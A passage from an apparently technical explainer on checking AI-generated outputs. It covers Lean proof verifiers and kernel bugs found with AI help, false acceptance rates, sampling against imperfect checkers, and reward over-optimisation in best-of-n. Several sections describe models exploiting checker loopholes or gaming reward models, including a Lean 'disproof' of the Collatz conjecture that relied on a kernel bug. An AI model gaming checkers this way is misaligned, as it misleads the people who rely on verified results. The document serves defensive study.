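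Other mistakes make a problem impossible to solve. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements that neither of two provers had solved in any attempt. Afterward, one prover solved 3 of them and the other solved 2.

Language models can help an auditor find misstatements, but someone still has to sort through their reports. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Choosing simple subject matter also helps. Adamczewski used integer sequences because their statements need few complicated definitions. An earlier AI system had resolved 44 conjectures from the same set, and a human review of all 44 found no misstatements.

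### What SafeVerify and comparator add

The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, for which Lean's own success message is not enough. SafeVerify and comparator are two tools for checking such proofs. Both start from a trusted file that states the theorem with "sorry" in place of its proof.

SafeVerify takes compiled versions of the trusted file and the submission. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, its page in Lean's package directory, explains that the tool runs both through the kernel again. It then checks that the submission contains the same theorem with the same statement, that the finished definitions are unchanged, and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. A theorem that never reached the kernel is missing from the compiled file, so the apply? trick fails. Proofs that use native_decide fail because it adds an extra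 axiom, though a user can try to replace the fast calculation with an explicit proof.

SafeVerify doesn't protect the computer while Lean compiles the submission. Adamczewski dealt with this by using three isolated containers with no network access. The model works in one, a clean copy of Lean compiles the proof in another, and SafeVerify checks the result in the last. Only the text of the proof leaves the model's container, so the model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

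Comparator has isolation built in. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, it works as follows:

1. It compiles the trusted file and the submission in a sandbox, which limits what any code inside them can change.
2. It exports both to a plain data format.
3. It checks that the theorem's statement and every definition behind it are the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
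5. It runs the submission through the kernel.

Comparing definitions is essential because a submission could otherwise keep a theorem's wording but change what one of its terms means. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator doesn't address the `apply?` bug. Comparator's documentation suggests that it does, since the kernel has to accept the named theorem itself.

Adamczewski rechecked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with comparator, and the number of resolved conjectures fell from 147 to 144. Comparator didn't confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only for lack of computing resources.

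The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the sandbox, comparator's code, and above all the trusted file and everything it imports. The user also must not have compiled the submission on the same machine beforehand, because code in the submission could have altered the trusted file.

Some challenges ask the solver to fill in a definition, and these need an extra check. Suppose a challenge asks for a statement X and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when X is. The intended answer for X is "true" or "false". A solver can instead define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself, and comparator will accept the trivial proof.

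### Bugs in the kernel

In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make the Lean kernel itself accept a contradiction. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, his method required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect comparator.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. The disproof contained no "sorry" but relied on a missing check in the kernel. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the notes for the next release, acknowledges that comparator alone gave no protection this time.

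The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that another programmer wrote independently. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers, who explain that the two kernels had unrelated bugs. Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but the old version wrongly accepted what the proof contained there. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

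If two kernels each accepted 1% of false proofs independently, only 0.01% would pass both. The real figure is higher if the kernels share a design or if a search targets false proofs that both accept. A second kernel still helps, because such a search has to find two bugs instead of one.

The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. Their next release, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, fixed another bug that affected people who used comparator with only the official kernel. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found these three with the company's internal models, and Nanoda had one of them as well.

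All three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they cast little doubt on proofs that people write in good faith. They matter much more when the proofs come from a model that searches for anything that passes. Comparator's strictest setting now runs several kernels, and its users need current versions of all of them.

### Measuring a checker

To measure a false acceptance rate, a tester gives the checker n outputs that are certainly wrong and counts how many pass. Often none do, but that doesn't make the rate zero. If the true rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false acceptances is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives

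f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A rate higher than this would have produced at least one false acceptance more than 95% of the time. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Wrong outputs tested, none accepted | Upper limit on the false acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A tester who runs 300 trials and sees no false acceptances can claim a false acceptance rate under 1%. A single false acceptance raises the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

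The same rule applies to human review. Even a reviewer who never misses a misstatement could find none among 44 conjectures when the true rate is nearly 7%.

Getting outputs that are certainly wrong takes some work. A model's own failed attempts are the most realistic, but an expert or a better checker has to label them. If 1% of the outputs labeled wrong are correct, a perfect checker will seem to have a false acceptance rate of 1%. Testers can also introduce errors into correct outputs, as Ulusan and colleagues did. To test a proof checker, they can ask a model to prove statements known to be false. Any proof that passes is a false acceptance, so nobody has to read the proofs.

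The test set also needs correct outputs, because a checker that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares Lean kernels, uses both correct and incorrect proofs. Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel rejects all 97 of the site's invalid proofs and accepts all 150 valid ones. The site also measures speed. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, while the fastest kernel needs about one minute.

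Applying the 3/n rule to the 97 invalid proofs would give a limit of about 3%, but this figure means little because the proofs are not a random sample. People chose them to test particular features of the kernel. They are probably harder to reject than ordinary mistakes, which would make 3% too pessimistic for everyday use. But the set can't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

### Why heavy search can raise the rate

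The 3/n rule assumes that future wrong outputs will resemble the ones in the test. Training and search can break this assumption by steering a model toward whatever passes the checker.

Suppose that a problem is too hard for a model to solve, but that one attempt in 10,000 uses a loophole the checker misses. A test with 300 of the model's attempts has a 97% chance (0.9999^300) of finding nothing wrong, and the tester would report a rate under 1%. Now suppose that a company trains the model on this problem, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Under the post-training formula given earlier, with the penalty weight β at 0.1, a pass multiplies an output's probability by e^10, or about 22,000, before rescaling. The loophole's share of the outputs rises to

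0.0001 × 22,026 / (0.0001 × 22,026 + 0.9999) ≈ 69%

The false acceptance rate has gone from 0.01% to 69%, although the checker is exactly the same.

Loopholes are most dangerous on problems that a model can rarely solve properly. If the model in this example had also found a correct solution once in 100 attempts, then after the same training about 99% of its outputs would have been correct and about 1% would have used the loophole.

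A search program can have a similar effect without training if it keeps the attempts that come closest to passing and varies them. Drawing more samples from an unchanged model doesn't raise the rate of false acceptances, but it does make it more likely that at least one occurs.

The kernel bugs of 2026 fit this pattern. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", because an earlier stage of Lean catches the error, so millions of everyday proofs would not have revealed it. People using strong models to look for flaws found several within three months.

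Anyone who plans to search heavily against a checker should therefore also have a strong model try to fool it. The tester can give the model some false statements, at least as much computing power as the real search will have, and a reward for getting one accepted. If the model succeeds, the tester has a specific bug to fix. If it fails, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the attempts are not independent samples of what a later search will produce. A stronger model may still succeed, so the tester should repeat the test whenever the model or the checker changes.

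## Drawing many samples and keeping one that passes

The simplest way to combine sampling with a checker is to keep trying until something passes:

1. Draw an output from the model.
2. Run the checker on it.
3. If the output passes, return it and stop.
4. After k failures, give up and report that nothing passed.

If the checker never accepts a wrong output, this procedure returns either a correct answer or nothing, and the only remaining decision is how much computing to use. Most checkers let some wrong outputs through, so the number of samples, k, and the temperature also affect how many wrong answers people use.

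### How coverage grows

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem to see how coverage grows with the number of samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects, a coding agent running on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt.

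Coverage in their experiments roughly followed the curve

coverage ≈ exp(−A × k^(−B))

where A and B are positive numbers that depend on the model and the task. Putting the curve through 15.9% at k = 1 and 56% at k = 250 gives A = 1.84 and B = 0.21. It then predicts 27% for five attempts, fairly close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. Reaching 65% would take about 1,000 attempts.

Each extra sample tends to help less than the last because the easy problems are solved first. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that, in the same data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of maths problems on average in one attempt but only 61% in ten, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

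Sampling also can't give a model an ability it lacks. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, drawing 10,000 samples instead of one raised the share of problems solved by the small model Gemma-2B from 0.02% to 7.1%, but the Pythia models, which were trained on less code, solved none.

The SWE-bench figures depend on an unusually good checker. Brown and colleagues checked patches with the benchmark's own tests, which programmers wrote to go with the real fix. Someone with a new bug report has no such tests. Even the benchmark's tests were inconsistent for 11.3% of the problems, giving different results when run again on the same code. A wrong patch that passes such a test one time in 20 is almost certain to pass at least once in 250 attempts. On 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests had the opposite problem and rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

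### Mixing temperatures

Brown and colleagues drew all the samples for a problem at the same temperature. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) instead drew 1,024 samples per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. They tested four Qwen3 models on five sets of maths, programming and social reasoning problems. Samples at different temperatures solved mostly the same easy problems but different hard ones. Together, they solved 7.3 percentage points more of the problems, on average, than the 1,024 samples drawn at 0.6.

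That comparison favours mixing, because the mixed set has about twelve times as many samples. Wu and colleagues report one fairer test on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. They drew 13,312 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, and these solved no more problems than 1,024 samples had. Mixing temperatures solved two more problems (6.67 percentage points).

Chance could explain some of the differences in results between temperatures. One problem asks how many zeros the function sin(7π sin(5x)) has between 0 and 2π. The model solved it twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. But if its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both settings, it would have a 14% chance of failing every time at 0.9. The run with 13,312 samples is better evidence that temperature matters, though it covers only one model and a few hard problems.

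The extra problems that the longer run seemed to solve may have been lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking numbers at random would match the answer key about 13 times in 13,312 tries. Wu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 compare the model's reasoning with human solutions on every problem where fewer than 3% of the answers were right, and it classified the late successes as guesses. GPT-5 can make mistakes, but the suspicion is reasonable. In Brown and colleagues' data, one grade-school problem had a wrong answer in the key, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct still matched it at least three times in 10,000 samples.

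If the provider has fixed the temperature, a developer can mix models instead, but the gain is often small. Iyengar calculated that combining Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B on maths would add 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

### What share of accepted answers is correct

Suppose that each draw is correct with probability p, and that the checker passes every correct output and a share f of the wrong ones. Take p = 1% and f = 2%. Out of 10,000 draws, 100 are correct and all of them pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 198 pass. Only 100 of the 298 accepted answers are correct, or 34%. In general,

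share of accepted answers that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

A false acceptance rate of 2% sounds low, but its effect depends on how hard the problem is:

| Chance that a draw is correct (p) | Accepted answers that are correct, f = 2% | Average draws until one passes, f = 2% | Average draws until one passes, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | 34% | 34 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 48 | 1,000 |

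The average number of draws is 1 / (p + (1 − p) × f). *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general form of this result. On the hardest problems, the search with the imperfect checker stops after one-twentieth as many draws, but usually at a wrong answer.

Drawing more samples doesn't improve the share. Let s = p + (1 − p) × f be the chance that a draw passes. The procedure returns a correct answer on draw i if the first i − 1 draws failed and draw i is correct, which has probability (1 − s)^(i − 1) × p. Adding this up over k draws gives

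chance of returning a correct answer = (p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The chance of returning a wrong answer is the same expression with (1 − p) × f in place of p. As k grows, both chances rise in proportion. With p = 1% and f = 2%:

| Draws allowed (k) | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Correct answer if f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 74% | 10% |
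| 100 | 32% | 63% | 5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 66% | 0% | 100% |

With f = 0, the share is always 100%, and extra draws only turn missing answers into correct ones.

Iyengar proved that choosing at random among all the outputs that passed gives exactly the same result as taking the first, so there is no reason to keep sampling after one passes. In his simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first pass saved 5 to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate.

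Checkers that reject some correct outputs do slightly worse. If a correct output passes with probability a, the share of passing outputs that are correct becomes a × p / (a × p + (1 − p) × f). When a equals f, this share is p, the same as for one draw with no checker.

### What happens when wrong code has a cost

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used. They checked samples with the original tests, then used a fuller set of tests, HumanEval+, to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models could not match GPT-4o however many samples were drawn.

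Stroebl and colleagues call the share of accepted programs that are wrong the "false positive rate". This is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate f, the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises as models get stronger while the false positive rate falls. Iyengar calculated f from the same data and got 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, probably because the strong model's mistakes are subtler. A larger share of the weak model's accepted programs is still wrong, because it produces so many more wrong programs. For example, with made-up success rates of p = 10% for the weak model and p = 90% for the strong one, these values of f mean that 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

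Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty between 0 and 8. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

This seems to contradict the finding that k doesn't change the share of correct answers, but that holds for a single problem. In a mixed set, the easy problems drop out after a few attempts and the hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. From these figures, one can work out what each attempt offers if all the earlier ones failed:

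| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of a correct program | Chance of accepting a wrong program | Worth making if a wrong program costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 13% | 22% | 0.6 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is worth making a second attempt but not a third.

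The best limit isn't always so low. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with the number of attempts, which made many more attempts worthwhile when errors did little harm. The calculation also assumes that the tests are equally weak on every task. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that f was zero for most tasks and high for a few. Where f is zero, a program that passes on the hundredth attempt is as trustworthy as one that passes on the first. A long run of rejections on a task shows that p and f are both low for that task, but not which is lower.

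### Newer models and stronger tests

HumanEval problems are short, and the models in that experiment are old. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, did a similar comparison for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks that people had screened for quality. They had GPT-5 write patches with subtle faults that the existing tests missed, and then write new tests to catch them. They ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents at the end of 2025, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184, or 20%.

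The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right, it failed on 37.8% of the tasks, and the original tests missed failures on 16.6% of the tasks. The false acceptance rate for this agent was therefore about 44%. For the second-placed agent, it was about 35%. These figures fit Iyengar's finding that a fixed set of tests misses a larger share of the mistakes made by strong models.

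Some of the new tests were too strict. Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks whose new tests required details of the official fix that a different correct fix might lack, and rewrote those tests. Leaving them out altogether would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%. The count also depends on how thoroughly the patches are tested. An earlier set of extra tests, from *UTBoost* (2025), rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches.

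A developer with a new bug usually needs a model to write the tests as well. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, tried such tests on 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks. The last two columns below apply the formula to their results:

| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass (at most) | Accepted patches that are correct, p = 50% | Accepted patches that are correct, p = 10% |
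|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 11% | 81% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 16% | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 14% | 83% | 34% |

These tests can help an agent that usually succeeds, but an agent that succeeds one time in ten would still submit mostly wrong patches, however often it retried.

Results varied widely between tasks. The tests by GPT-5.6 Sol caught every wrong patch on 48% of tasks, so all the false acceptances came from the other 52%. Some of the errors are debatable, because Lu and colleagues treated the official tests as the truth. In one task, a web server failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. The model's tests rejected a correct patch because they required an error message if the setting was empty, which the bug report never mentioned. They also ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check even though the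 bug report doesn't mention it.

### Making the checker stricter

When p and f are both small, the share of correct answers depends almost entirely on their ratio. Cutting f to a tenth therefore helps about as much as using a model that succeeds ten times as often. With p = 1%, lowering f from 2% to 0.2% raises the share from 34% to 83%.

Running the same checker again rarely achieves this. A set of tests normally gives the same result each time, and model judges often share blind spots. Iyengar studied eight judges on 500 maths problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53% and of correct ones from 93% to 95%. The number of problems solved hardly changed. The judges' mistakes overlapped less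 on graduate-level science questions, where using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 samples to choose from, it also raised the share of questions the system solved by 4.8 percentage points.

New tests help more if they are designed to catch the errors that remain. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes an agent that searches for inputs likely to separate correct programs from wrong ones. The agent exposed a faulty program that had passed all of a benchmark's tests. A developer can apply the same idea to two programs that both pass. If they give different outputs for a valid input that has only one right answer, at least one is wrong.

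### Adding randomness only where it is safe

The other way to improve the ratio is to raise p. A high temperature makes samples more varied, but it also introduces mistakes at points where only one token is right. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model solving a shopping problem. When the model reaches the price of a pair of cleats, writing "20" leads to the correct total of 115, while "30" leads to 105. Different wording elsewhere in the solution would do no harm.

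Their method, selective sampling, uses a high temperature at safe positions and greedy decoding at risky ones. They define the risk at a position x as

risk(x) = R(x) − average of R(x, v)

where R(x) is 1 if greedy decoding from x gives the right final answer and 0 if it doesn't. R(x, v) is the same measure after adding a randomly drawn token v. If greedy decoding would succeed and half the draws would ruin the answer, the risk is 0.5.

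Measuring this risk directly is slow, because the model has to finish the answer once for each candidate token. Five candidates at each of 300 positions would take 1,500 completions for one problem. Troshin and colleagues measured it on a limited set of training problems, then trained a small classifier to predict it from the model's internal activations. The classifier adds very little computation when the model runs. Uncertainty alone is a poorer guide, since a model may spread its probability over several tokens whether all of them are fine or only one is right.

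They tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of maths problems, drawing 25 samples for each. At temperatures of 0.5 or below, the method performed about the same as min-p sampling. At higher temperatures, it gave a better combination of accuracy and variety.

It is less clear whether selective sampling helps on hard problems, where people most want many samples. The training examples all came from correct solutions produced by greedy decoding. If the greedy choice at a risky position is wrong, the method may repeat that mistake in every sample. Troshin and colleagues measured accuracy and the variety of correct answers, but those measurements don't show whether coverage rises. The method also needs access to the model's activations, so customers of most commercial models can't use it.

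### Choosing the temperature and the number of draws

Let V be the value of a correct answer, C the harm from a wrong one that passes, and D the cost of making and checking one draw. If the checker passes all correct answers, another draw is worth making when

p × V > (1 − p) × f × C + D

Here p is the chance of success on the next draw, which has usually fallen after several failed draws. Suppose a correct answer is worth $100 and a draw costs 10 cents. With an exact checker, it pays to continue as long as p is above 0.1%. With f = 2% and a harm of $100, p has to be above about 2%. If the harm is $1,000, p has to be above about 17%.

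Temperature matters because it changes p differently on different problems. Imagine that half of the problems are easy and half are hard. At a low temperature, the model solves an easy problem in 50% of draws and never solves a hard one. At a high temperature, the rates are 30% and 0.5%. The table shows the result over all problems:

| Setting | Solved with an exact checker | Correct answers, f = 2% | Wrong answers, f = 2% |
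|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature, k = 3 | 44% | 43% | 4% |
| High temperature, k = 3 | 34% | 33% | 4% |
| Low temperature, k = 200 | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| High temperature, k = 200 | 82% | 58% | 42% |

A high temperature and many draws are clearly best with an exact checker. They also give the most correct answers with the imperfect checker, but a low temperature and three draws are better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 40% of the benefit from a correct one. A low temperature with many draws is the worst choice with the imperfect checker, because the model keeps submitting wrong answers to problems it can't solve until one passes.

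The strictness of the checker should also depend on k. Iyengar studied a coding agent whose patches were scored by a model judge. With one patch per task, rejecting those the judge rated below 0.5 reduced the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because this discarded correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. The best policy was to accept every patch with one attempt, apply a lenient threshold with two, and apply a stricter one with four or more. These results count a missing patch as no better than a wrong one. If a wrong patch does real damage, a strict checker can be the better choice even with a single attempt.

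To find p and f in practice, a developer can run a pilot on tasks that resemble the real ones and have trustworthy answers:

1. Draw about 32 outputs per task at each available temperature.
2. For each task, record how many outputs are correct, and how many correct and wrong ones pass the checker.
3. Use the formulas to predict the correct and wrong answers for each task at several values of k, and then average over the tasks.
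4. Choose the setting with the highest value after subtracting the harm from wrong answers and the cost of the draws.

Iyengar's own planning method is similar, but it has no separate penalty for wrong answers. On tasks outside the pilot, it came within 0.8 points of the best possible setting, while every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one task.

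Predictions have to be made for each task and then averaged, because checkers tend to be weaker on some tasks than on others. Iyengar instead used one average error rate for the judges on the science questions and predicted that extra verdicts would add 10 points, but they added 4.8.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of f on any one task. If all 32 outputs are wrong and none pass, f could still be as high as 9%. At that rate, most of the accepted answers would be wrong on a problem that the model solves one time in a hundred.

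## Choosing the highest-scoring of n samples

For many tasks, such as writing a clear summary or a helpful reply, some outputs are better than others, but no program can accept the good ones and reject the rest. Developers then often use a reward model, which gives each output a score as a stand-in for its quality. Best-of-n draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score.

A reward model usually learns from pairs of outputs in which people have marked the one they prefer. Training adjusts the scores so that the chance of people preferring output a to output b is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))), where r_a and r_b are the outputs' scores. A score gap of 1 then means people choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

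Best-of-n always returns an output, even when all n are bad. Drawing more samples can also make the chosen output less trustworthy, because each extra draw can raise the winning score, and a reward model is most likely to be wrong when its scores are very high. With a checker that only accepts or rejects, extra draws on a given problem don't make an accepted answer less trustworthy.

### Why the winning score is too high

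Suppose that an output's score equals its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 outputs then has an average score of 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. The best of 256 averages 4.0, again split equally. The tendency for thechosen output's score to be higher than its true quality is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

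The winner's curse means that the winning sample is usually worse than its score suggests, but this is harmless here because the winner's quality keeps rising with n, though more slowly when the errors are larger. When the errors have a standard deviation of 2, quality makes up only a fifth of the winning score.

Errors that are rare and large do more damage. Take a reward model that is exactly right about 99% of outputs, whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other 1% are worthless, but they have some feature, such as great length, that earns them a score of 12. Best-of-n returns a worthless output whenever it draws one:

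| Samples (n) | Chance of returning a worthless output | Average winning score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 12.0 | 0.0 |

Up to about ten samples, the gain from choosing among good outputs outweighs the risk. Beyond that, quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. Someone who watched only the score would think 1,000 samples worked best.

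### Measuring how far selection has gone

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones:

KL = Σ p_new(y) × log(p_new(y) / p_old(y))

The sum runs over all outputs y, and p_old and p_new are their probabilities before and after selection. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats.

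For best-of-n there is a simple expression. Rank all possible outputs by score and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. One ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The highest of n draws has density n × u^(n−1), and putting this into the definition gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 4.5 at n = 256. The formula assumes that no two outputs tie and that no single output has a noticeable probability of its own. Otherwise it is only an upper bound. If a model gives just two answers, each half the time, best-of-16 nearly always returns the higher-scoring one, and the true divergence is log 2, or 0.7 nats, rather than 1.8.

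### How quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of outputs. They could then select outputs with a smaller model and measure the true quality of those outputs with the gold model.

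For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

quality gain = d × (α − β × d), with d = √KL

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they went to 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. So if quality peaks at n = 16, it is back to the level of a single sample at about n = 4,200.

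Larger reward models had a smaller β and were more reliable under heavy selection. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also showed mathematically that independent, bell-shaped errors, as in the first example above, can't make quality fall. They therefore attributed most of the decline to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from data in which longer answers are better, then keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

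These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are old and weak by now. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt, and asked how far one can safely select given M human comparisons. In their mathematical model the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

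where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of compared outputs that are relevant to a new prompt. The part with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and nothing is known about any others, so the developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2M.

More data therefore raises the ceiling very little. With p = 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 4.7 standard deviations to 5.2. In the experiments, the peak gain grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, even after random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, though, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). They advise letting the KL divergence grow like log(pM), which for best-of-n means raising n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. This doesn't give a starting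 value, because nobody knows p.

Both studies used a model as the source of truth. If people's ratings differ from what they want, the actual decline could start earlier.

### A method that doesn't decline

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what any selection method can achieve when it can only draw outputs, see their probabilities and read their scores. Two quantities matter. One is ε, the typical error of the reward model on the language model's ordinary outputs (the square root of the mean squared error). The other is a coverage coefficient C, the average over ideal outputs of

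ideal probability / model's probability

Coverage here means something different than it does for pass@k, and a lower number is better. If the ideal is always one particular answer and the model gives it once in 50 draws, C is 50.

Huang and colleagues proved that in the worst case every method falls short of the ideal by at least ¼ × √(C × ε²). With C = 50 and ε = 0.02, the shortfall is at least 0.035 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Only a better reward model or a better language model can remove this gap, however much computing is used.

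Best-of-n does worse than this limit because increasing n has two opposing effects. It makes a good output more likely to be among the candidates, so the shortfall from missing good outputs shrinks roughly like C/n. But an output with probability p appears among n draws with probability at most n × p, so best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely. If the outputs that become more likely are those with the largest errors, the mean squared error can grow up to n-fold and the typical error can reach √n × ε. With ε = 0.02, this is 0.2 at n = 100 and 1, the whole scale, at n = 2,500.

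Even with the best n, making ε 1,000 times smaller improves the guarantee by a factor of only about 100. But for tasks where the ideal outputs are all about equally underrepresented, such as problems with a single right answer, a well-chosen n comes close to the limit.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ such that the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the outputs is 1. The developer sets β, and a higher β means more caution.
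3. Go through the outputs in random order and accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β). Return the first one accepted.

An output that scores below the cutoff has no chance of being chosen, and above the cutoff the chance increases linearly with the score. β and the range of the scores limit how much any output's chance can increase, and this limit doesn't grow with N. Drawing more samples only brings the result closer to the same target distribution.

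In the example with the worthless 1%, a β of 0.85 puts the cutoff at 6. The method then returns a worthless output 7% of the time, and its average quality is 8.1, whether it draws 1,000 candidates or a million. Best-of-n averaged 8.2 at the best choice of n, but had dropped to 3.6 by n = 100.

Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The figures show the change in accuracy compared with a single sample:

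| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 samples gave worse results than taking a single sample, but with the two strongest, plain best-of-n did as well as the new method. The comparison also gave the new method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for it and didn't tune n. A developer with a good reward model and problems like these loses little by keeping best-of-n. The new method is more useful when nobody knows how good the reward model is, because it protects against a weak one.

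### Finding the best n

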